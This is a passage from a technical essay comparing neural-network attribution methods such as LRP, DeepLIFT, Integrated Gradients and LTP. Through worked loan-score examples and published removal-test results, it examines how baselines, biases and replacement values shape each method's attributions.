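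and gives every applicant the same result as before. For the applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000, the inputs are now +1 and −1, and the score is still 12. The basic rule with the bias in the denominator gives income +6 and debt +3, and the bias absorbs the other 3. Before the recoding, income had +18 and debt −6.

The new figures are the same as those Integrated Gradients gave with the average applicant as its baseline. Whoever prepared the data changed the method's baseline by centring the columns, even though the method is supposed to have no baseline.

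### Other rules, other reference applicants

Deep Taylor decomposition offers a justification for several LRP rules. It starts from a root point, a reference input at which the function is zero. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) calls this point the one free variable of a Taylor decomposition and suggests that a good root for an image is a version with the object removed. Deep Taylor decomposition applies the expansion one layer at a time, so each unit has its own root.

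In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf list the roots behind several rules. Each rule starts at the actual input and moves in a particular direction until the unit's sum reaches zero, and that point is the root. For the applicant with a score of 12, only the surplus unit is active, so each rule implies a comparison with one other applicant. The table applies their formula to four LRP rules and to DLBacktrace's default mode with the absolute total. DLBacktrace's makers did not derive it from roots, but it fits the same formula.

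| Rule | Reference income | Reference debt | Relevance of income | Relevance of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0 | $0 | 18 | −6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | $6,000 | $12,000 | 14.4 | −2.4 |
| Z-plus | $10,000 | $20,000 | 12 | 0 |
| w² | $14,000 | $28,000 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| DLBacktrace, default mode | $15,000 | $30,000 | 9 | 3 |

All five reference applicants have a score of zero. Integrated Gradients would reproduce each row if it used that row's applicant as the baseline. DLBacktrace counts this applicant's debt as a point in favour because, as the last row shows, it implicitly compares the applicant with somebody who owes $10,000 more.

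When several units are active, there may be no single reference input. In the small network, the z-plus rule compares the input (2, 1) with (1, 1) at h1 and with (0, 0) at h2. The final attribution combines both comparisons, so a user cannot describe it as a comparison with one input.

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the Taylor theory does not justify the rules. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within a region where no switch changes, so a valid root must lie in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer cannot enlarge that region. They then consider two cases:

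- **The root stays fixed when the input changes slightly.** The attribution is then gradient × (input − root), up to a constant. With a root of zero, this is gradient × input, the kind of noisy explanation that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on.
- **The root moves with the input.** The attribution then also depends on how fast the root moves. The theory sets no limit on this, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any attribution at all.

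Even zero is often an invalid root. The heavy-debt unit, ReLU(debt − 5), outputs zero for an applicant without debt, but its slope there is also zero, so a Taylor expansion around that point would give zero for any amount of debt.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked the roots in a three-layer network with ten inputs and random weights. Across 1,000 random inputs, only 38.7% of the gamma rule's roots had the same gradient as the input, a necessary condition for lying in the same region. For 13.9%, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so the comparison explained nothing. The network was small and untrained, but one counterexample refutes a general guarantee. The result does not settle whether the rules give useful attributions in practice, since Bach and colleagues introduced LRP through conservation and did not rely on this theory.

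### LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

DeepLIFT is a backward method with an explicit baseline. It runs the baseline through the network, records every activation, and then divides the difference between the two outputs. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's "Rescale" version and the epsilon rule both work like gradient × input, except that they replace the slope at each activation function:

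- gradient × input uses the slope at the unit's sum
- the epsilon rule, with a negligible ε, uses output ÷ sum
- DeepLIFT uses change in output ÷ change in sum, both measured from the baseline

DeepLIFT multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline instead of by the input. With a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT matches the epsilon rule if the network has no biases and its activation functions output zero for a sum of zero, as ReLU and tanh do. A unit's output divided by its summed input is then the average slope of its activation function between zero and that sum.

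The sigmoid function does not meet this condition because it outputs 0.5 for a sum of zero. For a sum of 0.01, the output divided by the sum is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid or softplus functions.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network along the path from the baseline, while DeepLIFT averages the gradient at each activation function separately and needs only one backward pass. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, the two methods usually gave very similar results. They diverged in a recurrent text network that multiplies activations, because DeepLIFT's attributions no longer add up to the difference in output in such a network.

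### A function with a flat stretch

With biases, the basic rule and Integrated Gradients can disagree completely. The simplest case is F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticise gradients. As a network, it has one hidden unit, ReLU(1 − x), and an output that subtracts this unit from a bias of 1. Above x = 1, the output stays at 1.

At x = 2, the hidden unit's sum is −1, so the unit is off. The output is 0 from the unit plus 1 from the bias. The methods divide it as follows:

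| Method | Amount divided | Share of x | Share of the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| DeepLIFT from 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Integrated Gradients from 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Basic LRP rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Along the path Integrated Gradients takes from 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1. For DeepLIFT, the unit's sum falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, which also gives a ratio of ½ and a share of 1. The basic rule assigns everything to the output bias.

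Changing the propagation rule does not help. The hidden unit contributes nothing to the output, so the z-plus rule and DLBacktrace's default mode also assign x zero relevance. If the software leaves the bias out of the denominator, the basic rule divides zero by zero. Adding a stabiliser makes the result zero, and the relevance disappears.

Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP and DeepLIFT avoid flat regions by taking large steps from a baseline. This is true of DeepLIFT in this example, but the basic LRP rule equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, so it also gives x no attribution where the function is flat. The attribution to x drops from 0.99 at x = 0.99 to zero at x = 1.01, although the output barely changes.

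Suppose F were a credit score and x were savings in tens of thousands of dollars. For an applicant with $20,000, the basic rule would give savings a contribution of zero. This is correct in the sense that slightly more or less savings would not change the score. But it would mislead an applicant who wanted to know whether having savings had helped, because with no savings, the score would be 0.

### Keeping the biases in the account

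Srinivas and Fleuret object that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT solve this problem by making the attribution depend on a baseline. They prefer to report what the biases contributed. For any ReLU network,

output = sum of (input × its gradient) + sum of (bias × its gradient)

They call the two lists together the *full-gradients*. For F at x = 2, the terms are 0 for the input, 1 for the output bias and 0 for the hidden unit's bias. The bias terms equal the amounts that biases absorb under the basic LRP rule. The induction proof shows this if each bias is treated as one more input. An LRP program could therefore report the bias terms without further computation.

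Listing the bias terms alongside the inputs would make some puzzling attributions easier to understand. In the loan example, an extra $100 of debt more than doubled debt's negative relevance. The full list would also show the heavy-debt unit's bias term of +20, so a reader could see that debt had only just crossed a threshold.

The biases in a large network can matter a great deal. Srinivas and Fleuret also count implicit biases, such as the running averages in batch normalisation layers, which keep activations in a steady range. They observed that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones. The bias terms in a convolutional layer form a small image that shows where in the picture they arise.

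Srinivas and Fleuret build a heatmap called FullGrad from these lists. They take absolute values, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image, and add the maps. Only the original lists add up exactly to the output, although Sarpong and Commey write that FullGrad does too. The heatmap loses the signs and the scale, and it leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

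Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no saliency map, meaning one score per input feature, can in general have both of these properties:

- **Completeness:** the map and the input together are enough to recover the output. A second version allows a baseline and asks for the difference in output.
- **Weak dependence:** within a region where the network is linear, the map depends only on the region's weights and bias, and does not change with the input.

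The proof relies on counting parameters. A linear function of two inputs has two weights and a bias, but a map of two inputs has only two scores. Some different functions must therefore have the same map, so the map alone can't show which function's output is right. For example, 2x and 2x + 3 have the same gradient. The argument assumes that the map changes continuously with the parameters, because a contrived encoding could otherwise pack two numbers into one.

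Integrated Gradients is complete, and Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the drawback of this with a function that equals x1 + 3 × x2 when x1 and x2 are both at most 1, and 3 × x1 + x2 when both are above 1. All three points in the table lie in the second region, where x1 matters three times as much as x2.

| Input | Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (4.5, 1.5) |
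| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (6, 2) |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (12, 4) |

Integrated Gradients ranks x2 first, then tied, then second, because every path from the baseline crosses the first region. Gradient × input keeps the same ratio throughout, but its scores still grow with the input, so it does not satisfy weak dependence. It is also not complete in a network with biases. The basic LRP rule therefore lacks both properties in most real ReLU networks.

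### Dividing a value or a difference

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that a contribution has no meaning without a baseline, just as a car's speed has no meaning without a reference. People who don't state the reference are still assuming one, such as the road. On this view, gradient × input is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, calculated in a single step.

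They add that an input of zeros rarely gives an output of zero. For example, the object detector DETR produced box coordinates and class scores even for a completely black image. An explanation should therefore account for the difference between the actual output and the baseline's output.

Cui and Fan mention LRP only in passing, but one of their objections applies to it. They criticise ODAM, a heatmap method for object detectors, because it implicitly compares an internal layer with a layer of zeros that may not match any identifiable image. LRP's zeros have the same problem in networks with biases. In F, an input of 0 gives the hidden unit an activation of 1, not the 0 that LRP uses for the hidden layer.

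A defender of LRP can reply that it divides the output itself, not a difference between outputs. The lender's score of 12 is 3 × 4, and the 4 is 6 from income minus 2 from debt. These facts describe a single forward pass and don't depend on any other applicant. Sarpong and Commey write that every additive method needs a reference, stated or implied, yet they define the quantity that LRP conserves as the output itself. The two views concern different quantities. For F at x = 2, the value of 1 comes from the bias, while the difference from F(0) comes from x.

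The reply is right about what LRP divides, but the shares still depend on a reference point. The 6 and the −2 depend on measuring income and debt from zero dollars, and the recoded loan data gave different shares of the same 12. The reply's argument is therefore strongest for features with a natural zero, such as money owed, and weak for standardised columns or for pixels whose zero is an average grey.

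The output's zero point can also be arbitrary. A softmax classifier gives the same probabilities if every class score rises by 4. Suppose the small network supplies one of those scores, and its output bias rises from 0 to 4 as part of such a shift, doubling its score from 4 to 8. The attribution stays at (5, −1) if the denominator includes the bias but doubles to (10, −2) if it doesn't, although no probability has changed. Anyone who defends LRP as a way to divide up the output value should therefore include the bias in the denominator and report how much the biases absorb.

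Cui and Fan's test of quality is weaker than their argument about baselines. They propose judging an attribution by how closely its total matches the difference in output, but a method that assigned the whole difference to the top-left pixel of every image would get a perfect score.

### When two networks compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues require *implementation invariance*, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on the random starting point. If an attribution method lacks this property, two banks whose models make identical decisions could give a rejected applicant different reasons.

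They present LRP as a method that fails, using these two networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both networks output 1 at x1 = 3, x2 = 1. If the basic rule leaves biases out of the denominator, the attributions are (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. If it includes them, both networks get (3, −1). In ReLU networks, the version with biases always gives the same attributions to networks that compute the same function, because it equals gradient × input and gradients depend only on the function. The criticism is therefore correct only for the version that leaves biases out.

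Other rules are not implementation-invariant, however they treat biases. For inputs that are never negative, a network that outputs x1 computes the same function as one that outputs ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2). At x1 = 2, x2 = 1, both output 2. Every rule assigns credit of (2, 0) to (x1, x2) in the first network. In the second, the basic rule still gives (2, 0), but the z-plus rule gives (1.33, 0.67). DLBacktrace's default mode gives (1, 1), so x2 gets half the credit even though it has no effect on the output. This example shows that z-plus, one of the most common LRP rules, is not implementation-invariant, although Sarpong and Commey rate LRP as implementation-invariant for its standard rules on certain architectures.

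A method that also scores internal units will inevitably depend somewhat on the implementation, since the two networks have different units. An engineer studying how a particular network reached its answer may even want this dependence. It is harder to defend in an explanation for a customer, who does not care which weights the bank chose.

### Backward propagation as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* gives LRP a mathematical foundation that does not use root points. It treats a backward pass as a game in which a counter moves from the output to the inputs. The z-plus rule is the simplest case because it needs only one player. In the small network, each hidden unit supplies half the output, so the counter moves to h1 or h2 with equal probability. From h1 it always goes to x1, and from h2 it goes to either input with equal probability. It therefore ends at x1 with probability 3/4 and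 at x2 with probability 1/4. Multiplying these probabilities by the output of 4 gives the z-plus attribution, (3, 1).

The game needs a second player to represent negative evidence. When the counter crosses a negative weight, the turn passes to the opponent, and visits to an input on the opponent's turn count against that input. The counter can also leave the game through a bias or the stabiliser ε, in which case it never reaches an input. The paper proves that one version of this game reproduces the gradients of a ReLU network and another reproduces the whole alpha-beta family of LRP rules.

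This supports the view that LRP divides a value. The paper contrasts the game, which describes how relevance moves inside the network, with SHAP, which measures contributions relative to a baseline. But in the alpha-beta version, the payoff for ending at an input depends on that input's value times its weight, so a counter never ends at an input of zero. Recoding the data still changes the result. The theory also does not identify a correct rule, because each choice of α and β has its own solution.

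### Whether the impossibility theorems apply

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for even mildly rich model classes, users of common attribution methods cannot conclude that an attribution beats random guessing at predicting how the model would respond to a changed input. Stronger conclusions need extra assumptions about the training method or the data. The same limit applies when attributions are used to tell people how to obtain a better decision or to find features that the model should not be using.

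The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as a limit on every attribution method, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove a narrower result.

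The theorem does not cover the basic LRP rule in networks with biases, because the rule is not complete in this sense. At x = 2 it assigns zero to x, although F(2) − F(0) is 1. But a simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion. F and a network that always outputs 1 both have a gradient of zero at x = 2, so the basic rule assigns zero to x in both. Setting x to 0 would lower F to 0 but leave the other network at 1, so a user cannot tell from the attribution whether setting x to 0 would change the output.

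The basic rule reliably describes the effect of small changes to the input. Dividing a feature's relevance by its value gives the gradient, which predicts the output exactly until a ReLU turns on or off. Rules such as z-plus lack this guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover them, but that is no evidence that they predict the effect of larger changes any better.

Ancona and colleagues prove another limit that applies to the epsilon rule. Unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they analyse can ensure that, for groups of every size, the features' scores add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. Suppose a text model outputs 1 if two words are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either word lowers the output by 1, so each should score 1. But removing both also lowers it by 1, so the two scores should add up to 1, not 2.

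*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable across retraining and complete all at once. The proof, which was checked in Lean, holds for any model or attribution method and assumes only the *Rashomon property*, which means that equally good models can rank the features differently. If income and savings rise together, one training run may produce a model that relies on income and another a model that relies on savings. A ranking that follows each model changes between runs, one that stays fixed is wrong for one of the models, and one that leaves the two features tied is incomplete. The result applies to LRP and DLBacktrace as much as to SHAP, because the conflict comes from differences between the models themselves.

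## What happens when the highlighted features are removed

The theorems don't establish how well a particular method works on a particular network. Researchers measure this with removal tests, like the ones run on images and film reviews in the DLBacktrace paper.

### How a removal test works

Suppose a text model scores the review "great fun, slow plot" by adding a fixed amount for each word: +4 for "great", +3 for "fun", −2 for "slow" and 0 for "plot". The score is 5, and removing a word takes its amount away. The test has four steps:

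1. Rank the words by relevance.
2. Remove the words one at a time from the top of the ranking, recording the score after each removal. This gives the most-relevant-first curve.
3. Restore the review and remove the words from the bottom of the ranking. This gives the least-relevant-first curve.
4. Subtract the area under the first curve from the area under the second. The larger the difference, the better the ranking.

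The table compares an attribution that gives each word its true amount with one that omits the minus sign and so ranks "slow" above "plot".

| Attribution | Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| With signs | Most relevant first | 5, 1, −2, −2, 0 | −0.5 |
| With signs | Least relevant first | 5, 7, 7, 4, 0 | 20.5 |
| Without signs | Most relevant first | 5, 1, −2, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
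| Without signs | Least relevant first | 5, 5, 7, 4, 0 | 18.5 |

The area between the curves is 21 with signs and 17 without. A random ranking would give an area of about zero on average, because its two curves would look alike.

The test uses only the order of the features. An attribution of 100, 99, 98 and 97 for "great", "fun", "plot" and "slow" would also score 21, even though 97 would make "slow" strong evidence in the film's favour. A good result therefore does not show whether the signs and sizes of the relevances are right.

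Many papers call most-relevant-first removal "deletion". In the related "insertion" test, researchers start with every feature removed and restore them starting with the most relevant. This produces the same series of inputs as least-relevant-first removal, in reverse order.

### Images

Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP on VGG16 with 3,800 images and on a vision transformer with 1,000. At each step they replaced 1,024 pixels, about 2% of the image, with the corresponding pixels from a heavily blurred copy. They used ImageNette images for one network and CIFAR-10 images for the other, but the paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which dataset went with which network.

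The table gives the results for VGG16. The two middle columns show how far each curve fell below the original output, measured as an area. A good ranking has a large drop in the first and a small drop in the second.

| Method | Drop, most relevant first | Drop, least relevant first | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 2.65 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| LRP in Zennit | 2.72 | 1.02 | 1.69 |
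| SmoothGrad | 2.87 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| Plain gradient | 2.58 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Random order | 2.40 | 2.40 | −0.002 |

DynamicLRP's lead over Zennit comes entirely from least-relevant-first removal. It was better at finding pixels that had little effect on VGG16's output, but Zennit and SmoothGrad were better at finding the most important ones. The differences in the first column are small, since even a random order produced a drop of 2.40. Blurring scattered pixels seems to disrupt VGG16 regardless of which pixels are blurred. Lee and Millan Arias give no margins of error, so the gap between 1.77 and 1.69 is weak evidence that one program is better.

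Lee and Millan Arias removed four patches at a time on the vision transformer. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, compared with 0.10 for Integrated Gradients and about zero for gradient × input. The tie was to be expected because DynamicLRP had been set to follow AttnLRP's recommendations for this type of network. It indicates that DynamicLRP, the general program, can reproduce the more specialised AttnLRP.

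The large gap between LRP and the gradient methods is more informative, but the patch ranking may have widened it. Each patch's score was the highest relevance of any pixel in it, so in a noisy attribution a single stray pixel can put an unimportant patch at the top.

### Text

The best-known figures for DynamicLRP on text come from a test that checks whether the most relevant token lies inside the answer to a question, without removing any tokens. Lee and Millan Arias used RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, two language models trained to mark the answer to a question in a passage. On about 5,800 questions from SQuADv2, the token with the highest relevance lay inside the correct answer 93.70% of the time for RoBERTa and 95.06% for Flan-T5. It lay inside the model's own answer more often, 97.47% of the time for RoBERTa and 98.64% for Flan-T5.

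For comparison, they quote the 94% that Achtibat and colleagues reported for AttnLRP in 2024, but they did not run any other methods on this task themselves. A high score is easy to reach because these models output a position in the passage, so a program that just highlighted the marked answer would score 100% against the model's own choice.

You et al. removed words from film reviews classified by BERT, using short sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB. They removed the words with the attention mask, which makes a transformer ignore chosen tokens. For a measure called leave-one-out, they hid each token by itself, recorded the change in the output score, and calculated how strongly these changes correlated with the tokens' relevance. In a second experiment, they removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant.

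| Method | SST, leave-one-out correlation | SST, area between curves | IMDB, leave-one-out correlation | IMDB, area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP had a large lead in leave-one-out correlation on SST, but a lead of only 0.01 on IMDB. You et al. suggest that this is because longer reviews contain more words whose effects overlap. The area between the curves slightly favoured AttnLRP on SST and CP-LRP on IMDB, so neither set of rules was consistently better.

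The researchers looked for the source of the difference on SST by switching AttnLRP to CP-LRP's treatment of attention in one layer at a time. The correlation rose most when they changed layer 6 or layer 10 of BERT's twelve layers.

The last row of the table shows that leave-one-out is a poor standard for cumulative removal. On IMDB, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effect gave less than half the area of either version of LRP. Suppose a review calls a film both "great" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive prediction. Removing one word changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, even though removing both would change the prediction. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that an attribution is bad.

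In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test on a larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method, LTP, starts from the weights that turn the model's final activations into the score for one chosen next token. It then works backward, calculating the equivalent weights for each layer below while holding most of the network fixed. Multiplying the weights at the bottom by an input token's embedding gives that token's attribution.

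LTP is closely related to AttnLRP. In each attention head, it sends half of the signal through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, the same shares that AttnLRP's equal splits would give. It also uses AttnLRP's approximation of the softmax.

Jantsch and colleagues replaced token embeddings with zeros, once for the top-ranked tokens and once for all the others, and recorded the probability of the correct next token each time. The score is the area under the probability curve when only the top-ranked tokens remain minus the area when they are removed. Known 1000 is a set of factual sentences to complete.

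| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP came first on all three datasets. Its lead was largest on IMDb, where the evidence for a prediction is spread over many words. On SQuAD, where the answer is in one place, averaging the attention weights did almost as well. The main comparison leaves out AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether LTP improves on the method it most resembles.

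The results bear on the dispute over AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Jantsch and colleagues varied the share of the signal that follows the "content" paths, such as the values, rather than the "control" paths, such as the queries and keys. CP-LRP corresponds to sending all of the signal in attention through the values. On Known 1000, token rankings were best when 50% to 70% of the signal followed the content paths, which supports giving some credit to the queries and keys.

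LTP also did well without conserving relevance, so a method can evidently rank tokens well even if its scores don't add up to the output. On 200 examples from Known 1000, the normalised difference between the total attribution and the output score averaged 0.73 for LTP and 1.01 for gradient × input, where zero would mean perfect conservation.

### Tables

The most direct evidence for tabular data comes from computer security. In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, Arreche and Abdallah (2025) compared LRP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on neural networks that detect attacks in network traffic. They used the public datasets RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 (29 features), NSL-KDD (41 features) and CICIDS-2017 (78 features).

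For each method, they combined the scores from many records into one ranking of the features for the whole dataset. They then trained and tested a new network without the top features. This avoids having to choose a replacement value, but the new network may learn to detect attacks from features that the original ignored. If accuracy falls, the removed features held information that the others lack, but even if it doesn't, the original network may have used them.

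The results differed by dataset:

- **RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021:** accuracy fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 with the rankings from LRP and Integrated Gradients.
- **NSL-KDD:** accuracy fell, most clearly with LRP's ranking.
- **CICIDS-2017:** accuracy fell from about 0.85 to 0.79 with the rankings from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. With LRP's ranking it stayed the same or even rose.

Arreche and Abdallah suggest that the features in CICIDS-2017 contribute almost equally, or that hidden relationships among them keep accuracy high. The dataset does contain near-duplicates. Two of its main features are the standard deviation of packet length and its square, the variance. But all three methods ranked the same features, so overlap alone does not explain why only LRP's ranking failed.

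In a second experiment, Arreche and Abdallah kept the trained network and changed individual records. They varied the values of the two highest-scoring features between 0 and 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. They call the share of records whose predicted class changed "completeness", which is unrelated to the property that attributions add up to a difference in output.

On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, changing LRP's top two features altered the prediction for 96% to 100% of the records in each class, while changing DeepLIFT's top two altered it for 24% at most. On CICIDS-2017, LRP did best on denial-of-service attacks, with 97%. But it scored 0% on port scans, where DeepLIFT scored 98%, and 2% on web attacks, where DeepLIFT scored 100%. For port scans and web attacks, LRP's ranking clearly missed features that could change the prediction. On NSL-KDD, no method exceeded 46% for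 any class. Arreche and Abdallah did not try changing two random features, so it is unclear how much of each success is due to the ranking.

LRP and Integrated Gradients each explained 10,000 records in less than ten seconds on every dataset, while DeepLIFT, which came from a different software package, took between 11 and 23 minutes. The timings for LRP and Integrated Gradients don't show which is faster, because they must consist mostly of start-up time. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, LRP took 14.1 seconds for one record and 9.2 seconds for 10,000.

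Arreche and Abdallah ran every method three times and counted the top features that all three runs had in common. For a single record, each method returned the same top features every time. The rankings for whole datasets varied more. On CICIDS-2017, the three runs shared 13 of the top 20 features for LRP, 12 for DeepLIFT and 11 for Integrated Gradients. On NSL-KDD, they shared 13 for every method. They attribute the variation to chance differences between collections of records. An advantage of one or two features out of twenty is weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

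### Layers, heads and neurons

Researchers can also remove parts of the network itself. Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, tested attributions for whole layers. LAYA is an extra output stage that combines the activations of all the layers, giving each layer an input-dependent weight that serves as its attribution. The network has to be trained with this stage in place, so LAYA, unlike LRP, cannot explain an existing network unchanged.

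Vessio blanked each layer's contribution to the output stage in turn and recorded the drop in confidence. The table shows how well several attribution methods predicted the order of these drops, measured by rank correlation. Gradient × activation is gradient × input applied to inner units.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Best Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
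| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| LAYA | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Fixed weights for all images | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

LAYA's built-in weights ranked the layers worse than both gradient methods on all three datasets, but they did better at picking the single most important layer. On Best Artworks, which used a vision transformer with twelve blocks, removing the layer LAYA ranked first lowered confidence by 0.579 on average, compared with 0.573 for gradient × activation and 0.474 for Integrated Gradients.

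The first two networks had only three layers to rank. On CIFAR-10 the last layer dominated for nearly every image, which is why fixed weights did as well as the gradient methods. The test also blocks only the direct route from a layer to the output stage. Later layers still carry information from the blanked layer, so a small loss of confidence doesn't mean the layer was unnecessary.

Jantsch and colleagues removed attention heads and individual neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared LTP's ranking with several others, including attribution patching, a gradient method, and a simple ranking of attention heads by activation size. They ran the comparison on Known 1000 and a set of sentences in which the model must work out who received something.

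| Method | Known 1000 | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| LTP | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attention heads by activation size | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Random order | 7.8 | 5.7 |

Scores can exceed 100 because some components work against the correct answer, so a network that keeps only the supporting components can give that answer a higher probability than the complete network does. LTP was clearly the best method on Known 1000, but on the other task it did worse than a ranking that requires no attribution. Nearly all the differences between methods come from the half of the test that keeps the top components. Disabling those components brought the probability close to zero with every method except the random order.

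Setting a component to zero may also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Jantsch and colleagues therefore checked LTP against activation patching, which overwrites a component's activation and measures the effect on the output. On 200 sentences, LTP's scores for the model's 1,024 attention heads correlated at 0.80 with the measured effects, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

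This agreement is useful because patching requires a separate run of the model for every component. On SQuAD, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371. Relevance patching, a 2025 method, applies LRP to the same problem of finding the components behind a behaviour. Jantsch and colleagues cite it but did not include it in this comparison.

### Methods without a baseline, tested with one

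Most of these experiments replace a removed feature with something else, such as blurred pixels or zeros. The replacement is effectively a baseline, so even methods that avoid baselines are scored by how well their attributions match the effect of substituting one.

In the loan example, the test's designer can make either attribution look right by choosing what replaces the applicant's debt. Setting the debt to zero gives a result that agrees with the −6 from the basic LRP rule, while substituting the average debt gives one that agrees with the +3 from DLBacktrace's default mode.

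In any linear model, replacing a feature with a value r lowers the output by weight × (input − r), which is the share that Integrated Gradients assigns to the feature with r as its baseline. A test that replaces features with r therefore favours Integrated Gradients with that baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that when zeros replace the features of a linear model, ranking them by gradient × input gives the best possible result. The basic LRP rule produces the same ranking.

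They then consider replacement by noise, adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each "removed" feature, and conclude that the plain gradient is best. Their proof has a sign error. This noise raises each removed feature by 0.5 on average, so removing the features with the largest weights first raises the output fastest instead of lowering it. The plain gradient would be best if the noise were subtracted. The broader point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights with either kind of noise.

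Ancona and colleagues show the difference with two investments, a large one with a low return and a small one with a high return. Setting the large investment to zero loses more money than setting the small one to zero, so the large one ranks first. Subtracting a random amount of up to a dollar loses more when it comes from the small one, about $5 on average compared with $0.53, so the ranking reverses.

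Picard and colleagues found the same dependence in real networks. They tested attribution methods on ResNet50 with eleven kinds of replacement, including zeros, random noise, average colours and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods under most-relevant-first removal changed greatly with the replacement, and it was just as unreliable on a vision transformer. None of the methods they name is a version of LRP, so it is unknown how much the replacement affects LRP's scores. But Lee and Millan Arias used only blurred pixels, and another replacement could plausibly reverse a lead as small as 1.77 against 1.69.

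The results for Integrated Gradients on film reviews may be another example. The method ranked first by a wide margin when DLBacktrace's developers replaced words with a placeholder, but it did worse than both versions of LRP and attention rollout when You and colleagues hid words with the attention mask. Although both teams used a version of BERT, they may have set up Integrated Gradients differently, so the removal method is only one possible cause. Using the attention mask avoids choosing a replacement value, but You and colleagues acknowledge that it may still produce inputs unlike the training data.

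Insertion gave more consistent rankings on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were very unlike the training data, as judged by the network's activations. A method can score well on such images by quickly restoring something the network recognises, even if the network did not use it in the original photograph. With deletion, most of the score came from images closer to the training data.

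Picard and colleagues combined the two orders of removal by calculating the area between the curves, and found that the ranking of twelve attribution methods still depended on which of ten replacements they used. Earlier researchers had proposed this area as a more stable measure. Picard and colleagues attribute the earlier, more favourable result to a set of replacements that removed little information.

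Perturbation-based methods have the same weakness, because they use replacements to produce the attribution itself. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) varied the replacement and the shape of the altered patches for a network that finds floods in radar images, and some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. Schlegel and Hänsch warn that a standard grey patch can mislead on such images, because their pixel values have a physical meaning.

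According to Picard and colleagues, a good replacement should remove information without producing an image unlike those the network was trained on. None of the fixed replacements they tested did both. ResNet50 assigned some of them to a class with high confidence when they filled the whole image, so the network did not treat them as empty.

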